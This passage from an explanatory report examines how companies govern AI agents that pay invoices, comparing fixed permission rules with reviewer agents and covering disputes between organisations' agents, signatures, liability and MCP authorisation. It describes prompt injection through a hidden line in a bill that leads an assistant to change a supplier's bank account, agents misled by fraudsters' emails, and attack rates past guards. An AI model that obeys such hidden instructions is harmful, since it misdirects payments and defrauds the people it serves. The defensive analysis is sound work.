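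Some bad payments satisfy every rule. An approved supplier could send a bill for £1,480 for goods it never delivered, and the account, amount and time would all be allowed. Ma and Schmid accept this limit and do not claim that their policy allows only actions the user wanted. The company could add a rule that matches each bill to a delivery record, but that rule would depend on whoever fills in the records.

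### Fixed rules, reviewer agents and both together

A reviewer agent can detect things that no rule covers, such as a supplier billing for Christmas decorations in June, but it is not guaranteed to.

| Arrangement | What it guarantees | What it may also catch | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | No payment outside the listed accounts, amounts and times | Nothing else | A bad payment that satisfies the rules |
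| Reviewer agent | Nothing | Suspicious payments of any kind | Any bad payment that the reviewer approves |
| Both, each able to refuse | The same as fixed rules | Suspicious payments that satisfy the rules | A bad payment that satisfies the rules and gets past the reviewer |

The guarantees in the table hold only if every payment goes through the software and nobody can tamper with the rules or the list of accounts. The reviewer must also be unable to overrule the software. If the reviewer could override the £2,000 limit, a fraudster would only have to convince the reviewer.

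Using both permissions and a reviewer should stop more attacks than using either alone, although none of these studies measured the combination. In Alhindi's test with the script, permissions alone let 27% of attacks through. If a reviewer missed 17% of those, as auto mode did with real cases of agents going too far, about 5% of all attacks would succeed. The figure could well be higher, because the remaining attacks use permitted functions and may look like ordinary work.

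Neither rules nor reviewers consistently cause more lost work. In a small test in *CT0* (2026), a filter based on fixed text patterns stopped all 64 attacks, but the agent completed only 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 when it had no guard. One model-based guard let two attacks through and reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed from 23 to 22 out of 32. Another let four through and reduced it to 13. The test used only two kinds of attack, and a text filter is a much cruder rule than a list of approved accounts.

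The invoice company should put everything it can state exactly into rules and leave the rest to a reviewer. For example, if the manager can mark the £1,480 bill for broken goods "on hold" in a record that the agents cannot change, one more line in the payment rule will block the payment every time.

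## Agents that belong to different organisations

The invoice company can put a bill on hold because it controls its records, its payment rule and every agent involved. When a supplier starts using an agent too, the company can't read that agent's trace, switch it off or decide what it may do.

This can happen without the company noticing. The Australian AI Safety Institute warns in its report on multi-agent systems that an organisation may think it governs a whole system when a supplier has replaced the person at the other end with an agent.

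Dealings between agents that belong to different organisations still seem to be uncommon. Gradient Institute researchers consulted companies for their report in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connected agents even across their own departments. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set limits, but the suppliers' side is still mostly human. Much of the evidence on failures between organisations therefore comes from simulations, and there are no good figures for how often real disputes occur.

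### One owner, shared rules or neither

The researchers distinguish three settings by the minimum set of rules that any two agents have in common.

| Setting | Checks that still work | Who can act on a warning | Failure with no clear owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | All of them | That organisation | Harm that builds up from many reasonable steps, unless the organisation has made somebody responsible |
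| Several organisations share agreed rules | Each organisation's checks on its own agents, and any shared checks | Each organisation for its own agents, and whoever runs the shared system for what passes between them | A pattern visible only across organisations, if nobody has the job of looking for it |
| Agents meet in the open | Each organisation's checks on its own agents | Each organisation, for its own agents only | False identities, and faults that spread through services many agents use |

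A marketplace is a typical case of shared rules. Suppose a fraudster gets 20 unrelated suppliers' agents to send their customers the same new bank account number. Each customer sees one supplier change banks, which is normal. Only the marketplace can see that all 20 changed to the same account, and it can suspend those agents if its terms allow. The terms can also require members to test their agents together, since no company can test the whole system alone.

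In an open marketplace, the assistant may deal with a seller that nobody vouches for. The seller's reputation may be unreliable, because one party can create many agents that praise one another. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people. Agents are also poor at recognising deception. In one benchmark where agents played the party game Werewolf, the deceivers won 70% of games, compared with about half when competent humans play.

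Adding reviewers inside the company does not solve this, because none of them has better evidence of who the seller is. Fixed limits on what the assistant can do still work. For example, the assistant could accept a stranger's bill but have no means of paying it or adding the stranger to the list of approved suppliers.

### A disputed payment

Suppose the company runs an online service where suppliers' agents can submit bills and update the suppliers' bank details. On Monday, the account number on record for one supplier changes. On Tuesday, the office manager approves the week's bills, and the finance sub-agent pays £1,480 to the new account. The payment passes every test in the company's rule. On Friday, the supplier complains that it hasn't received the money and denies changing banks, but somebody has already emptied the new account.

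There are at least three possible explanations:

- A thief used the supplier's credential to request the change.
- The supplier's agent requested the change after reading a fraudster's email, although nobody at the supplier had approved it.
- The supplier's agent only submitted a bill, and the company's assistant changed the account because of a line hidden in that bill.

Each side holds only part of the evidence needed to tell these apart.

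| Question | What the company can show | What the supplier can show |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent the request? | Which credential came with it | Whether its own agent was using that credential |
| Did the sender have permission? | What access the credential gave | Whether anyone at the supplier had approved the change |
| What did the request contain? | The copy it received | The copy its agent sent |

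The two copies may differ, and either side could have edited its own. A digital signature would help. The sender computes it from the message with a secret key. Anyone can check it, and altering the message invalidates it. If the company holds a signed request that includes the new account number, its assistant did not invent the change. The signature doesn't show whether a thief had the key or whether a fraudster had misled the supplier's agent.

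The Gradient Institute researchers also recommend that each organisation sign the records of its own agents' actions and that members share a log in which they can detect tampering. They point out that signing a record commits an organisation to its accuracy but doesn't prove that the action happened. A signed message held by the other side is therefore stronger evidence than a signed record that an organisation keeps of its own agents' actions. The supplier has little reason to volunteer records showing that its agent fell for a fraud, and the company has little reason to volunteer evidence against its assistant, but an agreement made in advance can require both to hand over their records.

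The two sides may also agree on the text but disagree about its meaning. A field marked "authorised" could mean that the supplier's agent had a valid credential, or that a director had approved the change. The researchers suggest defining such terms in the agreement and having both agents confirm the terms of a transaction before it goes ahead. But if a fraudster has misled the supplier's agent, that agent may confirm the false account number. A change of bank details needs confirmation from a person whom the company reaches using contact details it already had.

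### Who bears the loss

If the bank does not recover the £1,480, either the company pays twice or the supplier goes unpaid. The agents cannot bear the loss. The Gradient Institute researchers explain that current law relies on there being a person or organisation that has obligations and that the injured party can pursue. They leave liability law outside their report and note that nobody has fully worked out how to apply many existing legal principles to what agents do. It could therefore remain unclear who has to pay, even if the technical evidence established exactly what happened.

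A contract can settle more of this in advance. It might make the supplier responsible for changes made with its credential until the supplier reports it stolen, and the company responsible for changes that its own agents make by mistake. The supplier would then bear the loss if a thief used its credential or a fraudster misled its agent, and the company would bear it if the hidden line had misled its assistant. The contract also needs a default rule for cases that the records do not settle, because each side could otherwise insist that its own agent acted correctly.

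One side's internal limits may not protect it. In another of the researchers' examples, a buyer authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. Letting the buyer cancel would protect it from its own mistake, but could leave the seller, who could not see the correction, with costs it had no way to avoid. The researchers conclude that the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

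Delays can prevent some of these disputes. If the invoice company told the supplier's finance office on Monday that the account had changed, and waited five working days before paying it, the supplier could object before the money left. Payments after genuine changes would be delayed too. In open systems there may be no contract, dispute process or identifiable party to pursue, so preventing a wrong payment matters even more.

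### What the Model Context Protocol can establish

The company could build its supplier service on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools and services. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) contains the rules for access over the web. In a typical case, they work like this:

1. The supplier's agent contacts the company's service without a token. The service refuses and tells it which permissions it needs and where to request them.
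2. A person at the supplier signs in through a browser and approves the access.
3. An authorisation server, which may belong to the company or to someone else, issues a token for that service.
4. The agent sends the token with every request. The service must check that the token is valid and that the authorisation server issued it for this service.

In the disputed payment, the company's records could show that the request carried a valid token allowing changes to supplier details. But MCP uses bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, so a thief could have sent the request. The token also doesn't show which account number the person at the supplier intended. Zhou and Zhang note that MCP and the Agent-to-Agent protocol standardise authentication and broad scopes, but not permission for specific operations. A general permission to update bank details covers the fraudster's account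 as well as a genuine one.

The record of who approved the access would be useful evidence. If the supplier's agent at first had permission only to submit bills, the service would have refused the change and listed the missing permission. Under MCP's rules, an agent acting for a user should normally respond by requesting a token with wider access. Somebody at the supplier may then have approved the request, perhaps without reading it carefully. The rules do not specify how the authorisation server should work internally. If the company runs that server, the supplier also has to trust the company's record of who signed in.

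MCP forbids a service from accepting tokens meant for another service or passing them on. The company therefore can't forward the supplier's token to the bank and has to use a separate credential for the payment. This prevents one service from misusing a token at another, but it also prevents the bank from using the supplier's token to check the change of account. Zhou and Zhang write that valid permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next.

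The July 2026 version of MCP added protections for agents that deal with several organisations. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an agent's software must now check the authorisation server's identity whenever the server includes it in its response, and must not reuse credentials from one authorisation server at another. These rules help prevent the software from sending secrets to the wrong server.

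### Adopted standards and drafts

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month. MCP's authorisation rules are optional, and the download figure doesn't show how many services use them. So a supplier that says its agent "uses MCP" has not shown that anybody authorised the agent's requests.

The rules also build on a mixture of finished standards and drafts. The table shows where the main pieces stood in late 2026.

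| Work | Status | Use in the disputed payment |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth's method for requesting a token for a particular service | Finished standard | Shows which service the token was for |
| MCP's authorisation rules | Published in July 2026, but optional | Show what kind of access the token gave |
| OAuth 2.1 and a new way to identify an agent's software, both used by MCP | Drafts when MCP's July rules appeared | Could help identify the software |
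| NIST's guidelines on protecting tokens | Final, but not specific to agents | Could help judge whether each side protected its tokens |
| NIST's work on agent identity and authorisation | Early consultation | No standard to apply yet |

NIST (2026) published the token guidelines in September. They advise US agencies and cloud providers on how to issue, verify and revoke tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). The supplier could use them to improve its security now.

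NIST's work on agents is at a much earlier stage. The draft by Booth and colleagues is a concept paper for a possible project, not a proposed standard. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing, says the draft received more than 600 formal responses and describes a planned demonstration project. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has released a summary of the comments, but its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence") still lists the work as soliciting comments, with a draft project description yet to come. In October, Booth (2026) followed up with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a blog post on design principles, which is not a standard either.

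Governments face the same problem internally. *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa, the US government had no unified system for identifying agents across its agencies. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) describes how industry groups, including GLEIF, which oversees identifiers for companies, and FIDO, which develops sign-in standards, are working to verify agents and obtain human approval.

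Some payment companies have already introduced their own systems. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026. The Gradient Institute researchers report that it lets the merchant, the merchant's bank and the cardholder's bank recognise when an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. This partly solves the problem of identity, but it does not establish whether the agent had permission to make the purchase.

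Strangers' agents are harder to identify. Standards exist for digital credentials that organisations can check without belonging to the same system, but the researchers found no widely trusted body that issues them to agents. They compare this gap to the one that Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically. The invoice company can avoid the problem with a known supplier by exchanging verification keys when they sign their contract, but it has had no chance to do so with a seller whose agent contacts it for the first time.
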